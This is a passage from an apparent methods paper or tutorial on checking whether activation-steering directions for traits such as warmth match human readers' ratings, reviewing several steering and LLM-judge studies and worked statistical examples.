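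The warmth protocol can test this, but only by comparing different messages. The two ordinary replies to a message follow the same text, so they have the same score before the reply begins, even if one turns out warm and the other cold. The service should therefore average the ratings of the two replies and correlate the 60 averages with the 60 early scores. A second model should read the same conversations up to the same point, because almost any model can predict a sympathetic answer to a message about a bereavement. If both models also write replies, as in the table, the service can check whether each model's early score predicts the warmth of its own replies better than the warmth of the other model's replies.

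## Steering the model and asking whether readers notice

To find out whether a trait direction affects how a chatbot writes, researchers have to change the model's activations and see how the text changes. They do this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the trait direction to the activations while the model writes. Suppose readers who don't know how each reply was produced find the replies warmer as researchers add more of the warmth direction. If equally large pushes in other directions don't have this effect, the warmth direction influences how much warmth the model expresses.

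### The steering formula

At the chosen layer, steering replaces the activation h of each token with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the trait direction and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes towards the opposite of the trait. The later layers work from h′, so the push can alter every token the model goes on to write. In the toy model with v = (2, 1, 2), a strength of 0.5 turns the activation (4, 1, 3) into (5, 1.5, 4).

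Steering always adds α|v| to the internal score at the steered layer, here raising it from 5 to 6.5, however the reply reads. A higher score therefore isn't evidence that steering worked. Correlating these scores with readers' ratings would also be a mistake, because α raises the scores automatically and, if steering works, raises the ratings too. To score a steered reply fairly, researchers should run the finished text through the unsteered model.

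The same α pushes harder when v is longer, so strengths from different studies are not comparable. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, express the push as a fraction of the typical length of an activation. For a developer who already has a warmth score, a more useful unit is the standard deviation of that score among ordinary replies. A push of two standard deviations moves an average reply to a score that ordinary replies sometimes reach, while a push of 20 moves it outside their range.

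### What the design needs

Researchers should test several steering strengths, including zero. Ratings that rise with each increase in strength are harder to attribute to chance than a single difference, and steering too strongly eventually makes the text incoherent. The prompts should not themselves call for the trait. If every prompt asked for a letter of condolence, the unsteered replies would already be warm and the ratings would have little room to rise.

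Pushing the model equally hard in random directions shows how much any disturbance of that size changes the ratings. Chawla and Dhiman steered a single neuron, one of 9,216 numbers that each layer of a small model computes in an intermediate step, while the model played a character texting a friend. Three language models rated how distant each reply seemed on a scale of 1 to 5. The first rater's average rose from 1.17 without steering to 2.92 with the chosen neuron steered. Pushing three random neurons equally hard gave averages of 1.50 to 1.83, so a random push could produce up to about a third of the rise. The human evidence is weak because the study has records from only one reviewer, who judged many pairs of replies to be about equally distant.

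Readers also need to rate other traits and the quality of the text. When a user asked Chawla and Dhiman's character for 9 times 6, the unsteered model answered correctly in all three trials. With the chosen neuron at the same strength, it answered correctly in only one, and some of the steered replies were like "Who cares about math". A rating of distance alone would not show this loss of accuracy. Similarly, Ogasawara and colleagues found that steering against sycophancy lowered warmth even when they did not steer warmth. A developer who steers towards warmth should therefore ask readers how flattering the replies are as well as how warm.

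### Six emotions at eight strengths

Diallo and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind with human readers. They used 53,994 Reddit comments that people had labelled to compute a direction for each emotion, subtracting the average for the other categories from the average for that emotion. They did this at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, then steered all the layers at once with the same strength, λ.

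The model wrote one text for each combination of 19 prompts, six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise) and eight steering strengths, from 0 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05. This made 48 texts per prompt, although the six at zero strength were identical. In earlier trials, the text had often become incoherent at strengths above 0.35. The prompts included comparing coffee with tea and describing a typical day for a family in the 1980s.

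Each of the 190 readers read all 48 texts for one prompt in random order, so ten people rated each text. Readers rated each of the six emotions, and the text's comprehensibility, from 0 to 7. The paper reports over 7,000 ratings, apparently counting one reader's answers about one text as a single rating. The table shows the average rating of the emotion the researchers were steering towards.

| Emotion | No steering | λ = 0.15 | λ = 0.30 | λ = 0.35 |
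|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 1.98 | 4.60 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 2.17 | 4.50 | 4.80 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 1.63 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 2.30 | 3.68 | 3.54 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.81 | 4.63 | 3.83 |

Perceived disgust and fear rose by about four points, and anger and sadness by a little over two. Joy started higher, because the unsteered texts were already fairly cheerful, and peaked at 0.30 before falling back. Surprise fell from 1.47 to 1.18. A shortage of examples can't explain this, since the surprise direction came from 5,839 comments and the successful fear direction from only 814.

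Strong steering also made the texts harder to understand. Comprehensibility fell from 5.83 to 2.77 under disgust steering and from about 5.8 or 5.9 to 4.1 under anger and fear steering, but only slightly under joy and sadness steering. Diallo and colleagues recommend strengths of around 0.15, at which the texts remained clear. At that strength, however, perceived disgust had risen by only 1.2 of its eventual 4.1 points, and the rest of the increase came at strengths that made the text harder to understand.

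This could mean that readers found garbled text disgusting. Diallo and colleagues did not test random directions, which would have been the best check, but the surprise condition provides a partial one. Steering toward surprise also degraded the text badly, yet disgust ratings fell from 0.76 to 0.44, and ratings of anger, fear and joy fell too. Garbled text alone therefore doesn't seem to raise perceived disgust. The comparison is imperfect because the surprise and disgust directions may differ in length, so the same λ may not steer the model equally strongly in both conditions.

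The statistical tests probably overstate how certain the results are. They treat the 190 readers as independent cases, but each combination of emotion and strength has only 19 texts. A few odd texts could have caused a small dip such as the one for joy. Generating more texts for each combination would help more than recruiting extra readers.

### Which emotion, and how much of it

The paper's abstract gives an effect size of 0.616 for disgust straight after a statement about steering strength, so it is easy to read the number as the effect of steering harder. It actually measures the effect of *which* emotion the researchers steered towards. The effect size for strength is 0.291. Both are values of partial eta squared:

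partial η² = variation due to the effect/(variation due to the effect + error variation)

The analysis of the disgust ratings separates three effects:

- **Target emotion (0.616).** This compares the six emotions, averaging over all strengths. It is large because readers saw far more disgust in texts steered towards disgust than in texts steered towards joy, for example.
- **Strength (0.291).** This compares the eight strengths, averaging over all six target emotions.
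- **Interaction (0.238).** This measures how far the effect of strength depends on the target emotion.

The effect of steering strength on the disgust rating is hard to interpret because it is averaged over all the target emotions, and only steering toward disgust shows what the disgust direction does. Between no steering and the top strength, the disgust rating rose by 4.11 points with disgust steering, by 1.98 with anger steering and by 0.44 with fear steering. It hardly changed with sadness steering and fell with surprise steering.

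The interaction comes closer to measuring whether adding more of a particular direction raises a particular rating. For fear ratings, the three values are 0.540, 0.113 and 0.179, so the gap between the effects of target and strength is even wider. Because the interaction also counts differences among the non-target emotions, the clearest report of a steering test lists the change in rating points for each direction side by side.

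### Readers saw several emotions at once

Those changes also show that the anger direction was not specific to anger. Anger steering raised perceived anger by 2.19 points and perceived disgust by 1.98. Readers also saw more sadness and, to a lesser extent, fear. Disgust steering raised perceived anger from 1.00 to a peak of 3.09, and fear steering raised perceived sadness from 1.18 to 2.28 at λ = 0.30.

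Diallo and colleagues also scored the texts with an automatic emotion classifier. As steering increased, its scores for the other emotions mostly stayed level or fell, so the directions looked much more selective than they did to readers. Anger was an exception, because steering toward it raised the disgust score more than the anger score. The classifier and readers may have differed partly because the classifier's scores must add up to 1, so a large rise in one emotion lowers the others. Readers rated each emotion on a separate scale and could rate all of them highly.

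Another possible reason is that steering can change the facts in a text, although Diallo and colleagues describe their method as changing only how the model says something. In their anger example, the unsteered account of a 1980s family has bacon at breakfast and board games in the evening. At λ = 0.20, the parents can't afford new clothes or a washing machine. Readers could reasonably find the steered story sad as well as angry. A warmth direction might likewise change what a chatbot offers to do, and a counselling service would want to know that before using it.

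### Steering towards relationships

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the closest large test for warmth in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model between a cold, formal style and a warm, sociable, relationship-seeking one. In a preliminary study, 297 people in the UK rated conversations at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Each person read three prepared conversations and held one of their own. Their ratings, on scales of 0 to 100, covered six qualities, including "cold–warm", "insensitive–sensitive" and "tool–friend", and three aspects of coherence.

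The average of the six qualities showed a clear linear rise with strength, while coherence showed no significant linear trend. A linear test could miss a loss of coherence at both extremes, but the researchers also compared straight and curved fits, and limited their later trials to strengths between −1 and 1. In those trials, people found the model most engaging at a strength of about 0.5 and liked it less at 1. In automatic tests, the sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at the lowest strength to 88.6% at the highest. A rise in perceived warmth could therefore be partly a response to flattery, and the average of six qualities can't show how much of it is due to warmth itself.

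Readers also noticed graded changes in another recent study. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) steered a model that plays the user in test conversations, and had six people rate each of 200 messages for brevity, informality and how gradually they gave information. The average rating on a scale of 1 to 5 rose at every step, from 2.23 without steering to 3.77 at the highest of three strengths.

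Researchers can also ask raters to choose between two texts. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), five raters each judged 200 pairs, picking the text that expressed an emotion more strongly and the one that was more fluent. A separate experiment compared texts produced by the same method at different strengths. The raters were the study's own researchers, so independent readers should repeat the test.

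### Injecting empathy at chosen places

Chebrolu and colleagues tested whether steering works better when researchers first identify where to apply it. They gave Llama-3.1 (8B) short exchanges to complete, such as a report of a disaster followed by "That's", and compared how likely it was to continue with a sympathetic word or a callous one. They estimated how much each layer and token position contributed to the difference, and found the strongest influence on empathy in layers 2 and 3 and the last 15 tokens of the prompt. They then built steering directions from at least 11 supportive or emotionally open texts and 11 dismissive or impersonal ones, and added these directions only at those layers and tokens.

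Three annotators who did not know the conditions rated 200 replies from emotional conversations on ten items, each with a scale of 1 to 5:

- **Content quality.** The reply fulfils the request, contains internal contradictions (reversed), and avoids needless repetition of ideas.
- **Contextual fit.** It follows from the previous turn and is consistent with earlier information.
- **Emotional quality.** Its tone matches the situation, has a proportionate intensity and stays consistent.
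- **Naturalness.** It sounds conversational and contains unnecessary repetition (reversed).

The ICC for the average of three annotators ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the items. Only 88 of the 200 replies were single responses, and the conditions were very uneven in size.

| Condition, single responses | Replies | Emotional quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering at the chosen places | 46 | 3.50 | 3.53 |
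| The same direction everywhere | 17 | 2.61 | 2.76 |
| No steering | 13 | 2.38 | 2.54 |
| Instruction to be supportive | 12 | 2.22 | 2.20 |

Emotional quality was 1.12 points higher with local steering than without steering, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.114). The overall difference of 0.99 points was not significant either. With only 13 unsteered replies, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Local steering scored higher than steering everywhere on emotional quality and overall (p = 0.031 for both), but because both conditions used the same direction, this is evidence about where to steer, not about whether the direction represents empathy. None of the comparisons among the 112 replies from longer conversations was significant.

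The items ask whether a reply's tone is fitting, not how much empathy it shows, and more empathy can make the tone less fitting. In one exchange, a person who was asked who they were sledding with wrote "My roommates", and the steered model replied, "You have grown up into such an amazing person." The annotators gave this reply a low score for naturalness, although steering had probably made it more empathetic, as intended. To test whether steering raises perceived empathy, researchers need to ask separately how much empathy a reply shows and whether that empathy is appropriate.

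### A steering test for the counselling service

The service could take 30 everyday messages from clients and generate 11 replies to each. One reply would be unsteered. Four would use the warmth direction, with pushes of −4, −2, +2 and +4 standard deviations of the ordinary warmth score. The other six would use three random directions, each with two pushes that match the lengths of the +2 and +4 warmth pushes.

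This gives 330 replies. If 110 readers each see one reply to every message, every reply receives ten ratings, and nobody can guess the purpose by comparing versions. Readers rate warmth and clarity, and a second panel rates flattery and positivity. The result would be convincing if warmth ratings rose from each push to the next and exceeded those for all three random directions, while clarity held steady. If flattery rises as much as warmth, the service has found a direction for agreeable replies in general.

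### Why control is different from measurement

Even a clear success in this test would not show that the direction's score measures warmth in ordinary replies. Steering shows what happens when researchers move activations along the direction, but whether the score measures warmth depends on how far activations move along it without steering, and on what besides warmth moves them.

Suppose steering the model ten units along the warmth direction raises the average warmth rating from 4 to 6, or 0.2 points per unit. Among ordinary replies, the standard deviation is 0.5 units for the score and 1 point for the ratings. If the same slope applies and nothing else links the two, the correlation between score and ratings is 0.2 × 0.5/1 = 0.10. Steering along the direction changes warmth effectively, but the direction accounts for little of the difference in warmth between ordinary replies.

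A direction may also vary a lot in ordinary replies for reasons unrelated to warmth. Suppose a model's activations contain two relevant numbers. The later layers use the first to set the tone of the reply, but it varies mostly with the topic. Pushing it changes the warmth that readers perceive, even though its value is a poor guide to the warmth of an unsteered reply. The second number closely follows the warmth of the text, so it predicts the ratings well, but pushing it has no effect because the later layers don't use it.

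How a direction is built can make it better suited to steering the model or to scoring its replies. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs to make relationship-seeking replies more probable when added to the activations and less probable when subtracted. They then chose among 32 candidates by how strongly each changed the replies and how little it harmed coherence. Neither step selects for high scores on replies that are already warm. Ridge regression on human ratings does, but it doesn't account for the effect of adding the direction to the activations.

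A probe can steer a state without measuring it well, as the models' self-ratings in Martorell and Bianchi's study illustrate. Steering along a state's probe moved the model's rating of that state significantly in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. Without steering, the rating was most closely associated with the matching probe in only 9 of the 32.

A failed steering test also does not rule out a good measure. Chawla and Dhiman chose neurons by how much their activity differed between contrasting replies. Some neurons from their early contrasts separated the example texts but had little effect when pushed. Steering along a direction can fail in this way because later layers don't use the direction, because the push is too weak or comes too late in the model, or because other parts of the activation carry the same information. Surprise steering failed in Diallo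 and colleagues' study, but projection onto the surprise direction might still predict how surprising readers find ordinary texts. Testing that would require unsteered texts that differ in surprise, and the study had only one unsteered text for each of its 19 prompts.

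## When a language model stands in for the human raters

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) generated 22,400 steered texts with each of three models for *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*. Ten human ratings per text would have meant collecting 672,000. Like most researchers who work with trait directions, they had an LLM judge score the texts and compared its scores with human ratings on a small sample. Such a study measures how well the steering or the internal score agrees with the judge, and how well the judge agrees with people. Even when both agree well, the internal score can still agree poorly with people.

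### Why two strong links can hide a weak one

Suppose the counselling service has internal scores and judge ratings for several thousand replies. Write a for the correlation between the internal score and the judge, and b for the correlation between the judge and readers' average ratings. If the service knows only a and b, the correlation between the internal score and the readers can lie anywhere in the range

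ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a and b are both 0.8, then ab is 0.64 and the square root is 0.36, so the range runs from 0.28 to 1.

To see where the formula comes from, rescale all three measures to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best straight-line prediction of the internal score is then a times the judge's rating, and the part it leaves unexplained has a standard deviation of √(1 − a²). For the readers' ratings, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of √(1 − b²). The correlation between score and readers is therefore

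ab + p·√((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

where p is the correlation between the two unexplained parts. It is the partial correlation between score and readers with the judge held constant. The two ends of the range correspond to p = −1 and p = 1. Multiplying the two known correlations to get 0.64 assumes that p is 0.

Flattery could make p negative. Suppose the judge rates only warm wording, and flattery varies independently of warm wording. In standard units, the internal score is 0.8 × wording + 0.6 × flattery, because the direction also picks up sycophancy. The readers' ratings are 0.8 × wording − 0.6 × flattery, because readers find flattery insincere. Both correlate with the judge at 0.8, but they correlate with each other at only 0.28 (0.64 − 0.36).

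| Score and judge | Judge and readers | Lowest possible for score and readers | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.02 | 1.00 |

The range applies only if all the correlations describe the same texts, and published figures rarely do. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, steered models along directions for personality traits and had a judge score their answers to a questionnaire. For most traits, steering strength and personality score correlated above 0.9. This correlation is across steering strengths, so it can't be combined with a judge's agreement with people on single, unsteered replies.

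### What three human checks could detect

In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, GPT-4o labeled the emotion in each open-ended text. By these labels, prompts with examples produced the requested emotion in up to 87% of texts, steering at two middle layers in about 75%, and two kinds of fine-tuning in 74% and 58%. Five of the study's authors then compared texts from the best version of each method. They chose the prompted texts most often and the texts steered at the middle layers second most often. This ranking broadly matches GPT-4o's, but the margins were smaller. Krippendorff's α for the five raters was about 0.59, which means that two raters agreed on about 80% of comparisons if both answers were equally common.

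If the authors all judged the same 200 comparisons, spread evenly across all pairings of the five methods, each method appeared in 80. A win rate of 50% would then have a 95% interval of about 39% to 61%. That is narrow enough to confirm a large gap, such as the one between prompting and the weaker kind of fine-tuning, but too wide to confirm the one-point gap between steering and the better kind of fine-tuning.

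The comparison also gives little evidence about whether GPT-4o agrees with human raters on single texts. GPT-4o named the emotion in each text, while the authors picked the more emotional of two texts. The paper compares only the resulting rankings of methods, and errors on single texts largely cancel out in those rankings.

Zeng and colleagues compared their judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, with people item by item. The judge was given a steered output and an unsteered one and picked the one that showed more of some quality, such as happiness. About half the time the question named the opposite quality, such as sadness, so the judge couldn't do well just by spotting the steered output. Human reviewers, three per pair, answered the same kind of question about 320 other pairs without knowing which output was steered. The judge agreed with their majority vote at κ = 0.62.

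The 320 pairs cover eight concepts, including emotion, size and colour. Half of the outputs are images, and only 20 pairs are texts steered for emotion. If chance agreement was 40%, the 95% interval for κ is about 0.54 to 0.70 for all 320 pairs. For 20 pairs with the same κ, it would be about 0.31 to 0.93. So we can't tell from the overall κ whether the judge recognises happiness in text as well as it recognises red in a picture. The judge's prompt also included ten example pairs on which the reviewers had agreed. If those came from the 320, the κ is slightly too high.

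Feng and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score replies from 0 to 100 for each of ten traits, and they checked their judges against human experts and other language models. This check is harder to pass for some traits than for others. As steering strength rose from 0 to 2, the judge's score for "outgoing" rose from 45 to 98, a change that experts should easily notice. For "compassionate", the trait closest to warmth, it rose only from 90.8 to 97.1. If experts' ratings of single replies had a standard deviation of 15 points, the experts would need to rate about 90 replies at each strength to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. A judge could therefore correlate well with experts over all ten traits and still miss small differences in compassion. Agreement with other language models is weaker evidence, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

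### One judge for building and scoring

If the same judge both selects the texts used to build a direction and scores the results of steering, its errors can make the direction look better than it is.

Suppose a judge model rates replies as warmer when they contain exclamation marks, but human readers don't. Researchers generate warm and cold replies with the same average number of exclamation marks, then keep the half of the warm replies that the judge rates warmest and the half of the cold replies that it rates coldest. If the judge gives equal weight to real warmth and exclamation marks, and the two vary equally and independently among replies to the same instruction, the warm replies they keep will be 0.56 standard deviations above average in exclamation marks and the cold ones 0.56 below. The filter has created a difference of 1.1 standard deviations between the two groups. A direction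 built from these replies will include exclamation marks, so steering along it may add them, and the judge will then rate the steered replies as warmer partly for that reason.

Scoring the results with a judge from another developer removes errors specific to one model, but not errors that models share. Researchers can test the filter directly by having people rate 50 replies it kept and 50 it discarded, all written under the warm instruction. If they find the two groups equally warm, the filter is selecting for something other than warmth.

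Errors can also come from the definition of the trait. For each trait, Feng and colleagues had a language model write the contrast prompts, the test questions and the judge's scoring guide. If that model treated compassion mainly as apologising, the direction and the guide would both be skewed towards apologies, and so would the scores of any other judge using that guide. Feng and colleagues examined how much it matters which model writes these materials. Zeng and colleagues used Gemini models to help create the contrasting examples and test prompts, and another Gemini model to judge the outputs. They inspected all the image pairs themselves, which would have caught obvious failures but might have missed a narrow idea of what happiness looks like.

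### Twenty runs are not twenty readers

Language models can closely match average human ratings. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and four other models repeat earlier studies in which people rated words and images. Each model did every task 20 times. For words, GPT-4o's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93 for basic emotions such as happiness and fear, 0.90 for valence and 0.79 for arousal. The original ratings were public, so GPT-4o may have seen some of them in training. The study also did not test ratings of whole replies.

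Ratings of the same item varied less across a model's runs than across people. The spread of a model's ratings therefore can't show which replies readers would disagree about, or replace an estimate of how reliable human ratings are. High agreement between runs may just mean that the model makes the same mistakes each time.

Averaging more runs of a judge model doesn't remove the mistakes it repeats in every run. Suppose part of the judge's error on a reply is the same in every run, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across replies, and the rest changes from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The typical error is 0.85 points for one run and still 0.80 for the average of 20. Averaging human readers' ratings works better because more of their error differs from person to person.

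### SocioT Warmth

A language model can also supply a warmth measure without giving a rating. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, introduced SocioT, a set of measures that compare how probable a text is after different opening phrases. For warmth, the phrases are "The friend said", "The lover said", "The mentor said" and "The idol said". For coldness, the speakers are a stranger, an enemy, an examiner and a dictator. The score of a text s is

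T(s) = log(P_warm(s)/P_cold(s))

P_warm(s) is the sum of the probabilities that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gives to each of the four warm phrases followed by the text. P_cold(s) is the same sum for the cold phrases. Cheng and colleagues compute each probability 100 times and average the results. If the warm total is 6 × 10⁻²⁰ and the cold total is 4 × 10⁻²⁰, the ratio is 1.5 and the score is 0.41. Each probability covers the opening phrase as well as the text, so the score also depends on how common the phrases are, and a score of zero doesn't necessarily mean the text is neutral.

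Ibrahim and colleagues used this measure to track five models while training them to be warmer. The scores rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers used the models from that point in their accuracy tests. GPT-4o had rewritten the training replies to sound warmer and GPT-2 was used to measure the result, so the same model did not do both.

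The human validation of SocioT Warmth is modest. Four students who knew the project read 60 texts written by language models and 60 from the web, and decided whether each came from a warm or a cold source. Fleiss' κ, a version of κ for more than two raters, was above 0.4 in both sets. Texts that most of the students called warm had significantly higher SocioT Warmth scores (p < 0.01). With 60 texts split evenly between the labels, a correlation of about 0.33 would reach that significance level. The actual correlation may be much higher, but the p-value alone doesn't show that. If it were 0.33, an internal score that correlated with SocioT Warmth at 0.8 could correlate with the students' labels anywhere from −0.30 to 0.83.

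The measure also responds to informal style. Among texts by language models, those with high warmth scores used more personal pronouns and positive words, while those with low scores had longer words and sentences. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the preprint of the study, describes making the training replies warmer with instructions that ask for contractions and a relaxed style as well as empathy. A model could therefore score higher partly by becoming more casual. In the preprint's version of the measure, the warm phrases also begin with "My" and the cold ones with "The", which adds a second difference between them.

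SocioT uses only the first 300 characters of a text. In the accuracy tests, the warm models' replies averaged 734 characters, so the score for a reply of that length would be based on about 40% of it. The score would not reflect an abrupt ending after a sympathetic opening.

The published version of the study adds human ratings, which confirmed that the trained models' outputs seemed warmer than those of the original models. These ratings support the comparison between models that the study needed, but a service that wants to rank individual replies would need ratings of those replies.

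### Combining human and judge ratings

A judge model can still make a human study more precise. In prediction-powered inference, the judge rates every text, readers rate a random sample, and researchers use the sample to estimate and remove the judge's average error. Suppose the judge's average warmth rating for 5,200 replies is 5.4, and its ratings for a random sample of 200 are on average 0.7 points higher than the readers'. The corrected average for all 5,200 is 4.7.

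The same idea works for the relation between the internal score and readers' ratings. The counselling service could proceed as follows, again with invented results:

1. **Score every reply.** Compute the internal score and the judge's rating for all 5,200 ordinary replies. Fix the judge and its prompt beforehand, and keep any replies that appear as examples in the prompt out of the set.

2. **Draw a stratified sample.** Sort the replies into nine groups by low, middle or high internal score and low, middle or high judge rating. Choose 200 at random within the groups, taking a larger share from those where score and judge disagree. These groups are usually small, and a simple random sample might contain too few of their replies to show which measure the readers agree with.

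3. **Collect human ratings.** Have ten readers rate each chosen reply, as in the warmth protocol. This takes 2,000 ratings instead of 52,000.

4. **Weight the sample.** Give each rated reply a weight equal to the number of replies in its group divided by the number rated. If 100 replies have a high internal score and a low judge rating, and readers rate 20 of them, each of the 20 has a weight of 5.

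5. **Find the judge's slope.** Over all 5,200 replies, fit a straight line that predicts the judge's rating from the internal score. Suppose the rating rises by 0.80 points for each standard deviation of the score.

6. **Find the correction.** For the 200 replies, subtract the judge's rating from the human rating, and fit a weighted line that predicts this difference from the internal score. Suppose the slope is −0.40, which means that the judge overrates high-scoring replies compared with low-scoring ones.

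7. **Add the slopes.** The corrected slope is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 rating points per standard deviation of the score. To turn it into a correlation, divide by the weighted standard deviation of the human ratings. If that is 1 point, the correlation is 0.40.

8. **Calculate an interval.** Repeat steps 4 to 7 on bootstrap samples that preserve the nine groups and keep replies to the same message together.

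Suppose the judge's ratings also have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate with the readers' at 0.8. The score's correlation with the judge is also 0.8, so multiplying the two would have suggested a correlation of 0.64 between the score and the readers' ratings instead of 0.40. With a simple random sample of 200 independent replies, the standard error of the corrected slope would be about 0.036, compared with 0.065 from the human ratings alone. Without the judge, matching that precision would require human ratings of more than 600 replies.

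A poor judge makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it, provided that the sample is random within each group and large enough. If the judge's and readers' ratings have equal standard deviations but correlate at 0.5, the difference between them varies as much as the readers' ratings do, so the judge doesn't help estimate the average. A refinement of the method multiplies the judge's ratings by a number estimated from the data, which gives a weak judge less influence. If that number is zero, the estimate uses only the readers' ratings.

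The correction applies to averages and slopes, so the judge's rating of any single reply may still be wrong. The ten-reader averages are noisy, so researchers can also correct the 0.40 correlation for the averages' reliability in the usual way. When the service changes its chatbot or the judge, it needs a new sample of human ratings, because the old one may no longer reflect the judge's errors.

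## What a mismatch means

Once the counselling service has a score and a rating for every reply, it can list the replies where the two differ most. The score could be wrong in every case, or it could have detected something readers missed, but other explanations are often just as plausible. Most of these predict different results when researchers change one thing and measure again.

### How much of the gap is noise

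The service first uses its calibration line to convert each score into a predicted rating, so that both numbers are in the same unit. With the correlation of 0.55 and the standard deviation of 1 point used earlier, the typical gap between predicted and actual ratings is 0.84 points. A reply that readers rate 2 points below its predicted rating is therefore unusual enough to investigate.

Part of that gap will probably disappear when ten other readers rate the reply. The score correlates with the ratings at 0.55, so the gaps have a variance of 1 − 0.55² = 0.70. If the averaged ratings have a reliability of 0.80, noise in the ratings accounts for 0.20 of this. With new readers, a gap should shrink to (0.70 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.71 of its size on average, so a gap of 2 points should fall to about 1.4. If the score correlated with the ratings at 0.85, the gaps would have a variance of only 0.28, and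 the same 2 points should fall to about 0.6. Noise in the ratings therefore explains more of a 2-point gap when the score is better. New ratings are cheap, so the service should collect them before it tries anything else.

### Patterns, explanations and tests

Each test in the table changes or adds one thing. The last column gives the result that would support the explanation.

| Pattern | Possible explanation | Test | Supporting result |
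|---|---|---|---|
| High score, low rating | Rater noise | Have ten new readers rate the reply | The rating rises towards the prediction |
| High score, low rating | The direction also picks up flattery | Cut the flattery and keep the rest | The score falls and the rating doesn't |
| High score, low rating | The warmth belongs to the user or the topic | Put the reply after a flatly worded message with the same request | The score falls and the rating doesn't |
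| High score, low rating | The model has an internal signal that it doesn't express | Have a second model score the text, then continue the conversation with fewer limits on tone | Only the writer's own score is high, and its later replies are warm |
| Low score, high rating | Rater noise | Have ten new readers rate the reply | The rating falls towards the prediction |
| Low score, high rating | Readers use a cue that the direction misses | Remove the cue | The rating falls and the score doesn't |
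| Low score, high rating | The average over tokens hides a short warm passage | Score each sentence | One sentence scores high, and readers point to the same one |
| Low score, high rating | Readers and the direction differ on what warmth means | Ask separately about friendliness and sincerity | The score follows one and the warmth ratings follow the other |
| Same order, different levels | The score's scale is arbitrary | Calibrate on some messages and test on others | The difference disappears |
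| Same order, different levels | The panel is unusually strict or generous | Have a second panel use the same anchors | The average rating shifts |
| Agreement on some topics only | Replies on the other topics hardly vary | Compare errors in rating points | The errors are similar on every topic |
| Agreement on some topics only | The contrast prompts covered too few topics | Rebuild the direction with prompts on the missing topics | Agreement improves on new messages |
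| Agreement for some readers only | One group's ratings are noisier | Correct each group's correlation for noise | The corrected correlations are similar |
| Agreement for some readers only | The groups mean different things by warmth | Correlate the groups' average ratings | Each group is consistent, but the groups disagree |

Low agreement on one topic often has a harmless cause: the scores vary less on that topic, which lowers the correlation. For example, the score might correlate with ratings at 0.70 for replies about bereavement but vary only a quarter as much for replies about account problems. If the regression line and the scatter around it are the same for both topics, the correlation for account problems is only 0.24, even though the predictions are just as accurate.

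A high internal score that doesn't match readers' ratings could always be explained by saying that the model has the signal but doesn't express it in the text. This explanation therefore needs the most evidence. It can be tested only when it predicts something else, such as how the model behaves later in the conversation.

### Eighty people predict their own chatbots

Karny and colleagues found a large mismatch in levels. They asked 80 people in the United States to each write instructions, at least 100 characters long, for a chatbot that gives emotional support in difficult times. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Participants then predicted eight of its traits on scales of 0 to 10 between opposites, such as sycophantic and honest. Next, 42 participants saw a chart of the chatbot's internal scores, and the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone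 then had ten minutes to chat with the chatbot and revise its instructions.

The trait directions came from contrasting instructions that produced 400 responses. The researchers scored the last token of each participant's instructions and rescaled positive and negative scores by the extremes from their specially written prompts. They split each scale in two, so an empathy score of 0.3 became 0.3 for "empathetic" and 0 for "unempathetic".

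Predictions and scores correlated for all fifteen traits that the researchers analysed. They excluded "toxic" because no chatbot had a positive score for it. For empathy the correlation was 0.683, so people who expected a more empathetic chatbot tended to write instructions that scored higher for empathy. But the average prediction differed significantly from the average score for eleven of the fifteen traits.

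| Scale | Predictions above the scores | Predictions below the scores | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Empathetic (0.74) | | Unempathetic |
| Encouragement | Encouraging (1.19) | | Discouraging |
| Hallucination | Factual (0.98) | | Hallucinatory |
| Sycophancy | Honest (1.06) | Sycophantic (0.42) | |
| Funniness | Funny (1.04) | Serious (1.82) | |
| Formality | Casual (1.06) | Formal (0.35) | |
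| Sociality | Antisocial (0.23) | | Social |
| Toxicity | | Respectful | |

Karny and colleagues treat the scores as the chatbot's actual behaviour, calling them "ground truth" and describing the users as miscalibrated. They conclude that people cannot reliably predict a chatbot's behaviour from its instructions. Some evidence supports this use of the scores. When a language model wrote the instructions, the scores for most traits rose with the requested strength of the trait. One participant who had asked for honesty saw on the chart that the chatbot wasn't prioritising it, and then received false information from the chatbot.

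People's predictions and the scores both came from the instructions, and nobody rated the replies. The correlation of 0.683 therefore shows only that the predictions and scores vary similarly across instructions. Without ratings of the replies, the differences in level cannot show whether the predictions or the scores are wrong about the chatbot's behaviour.

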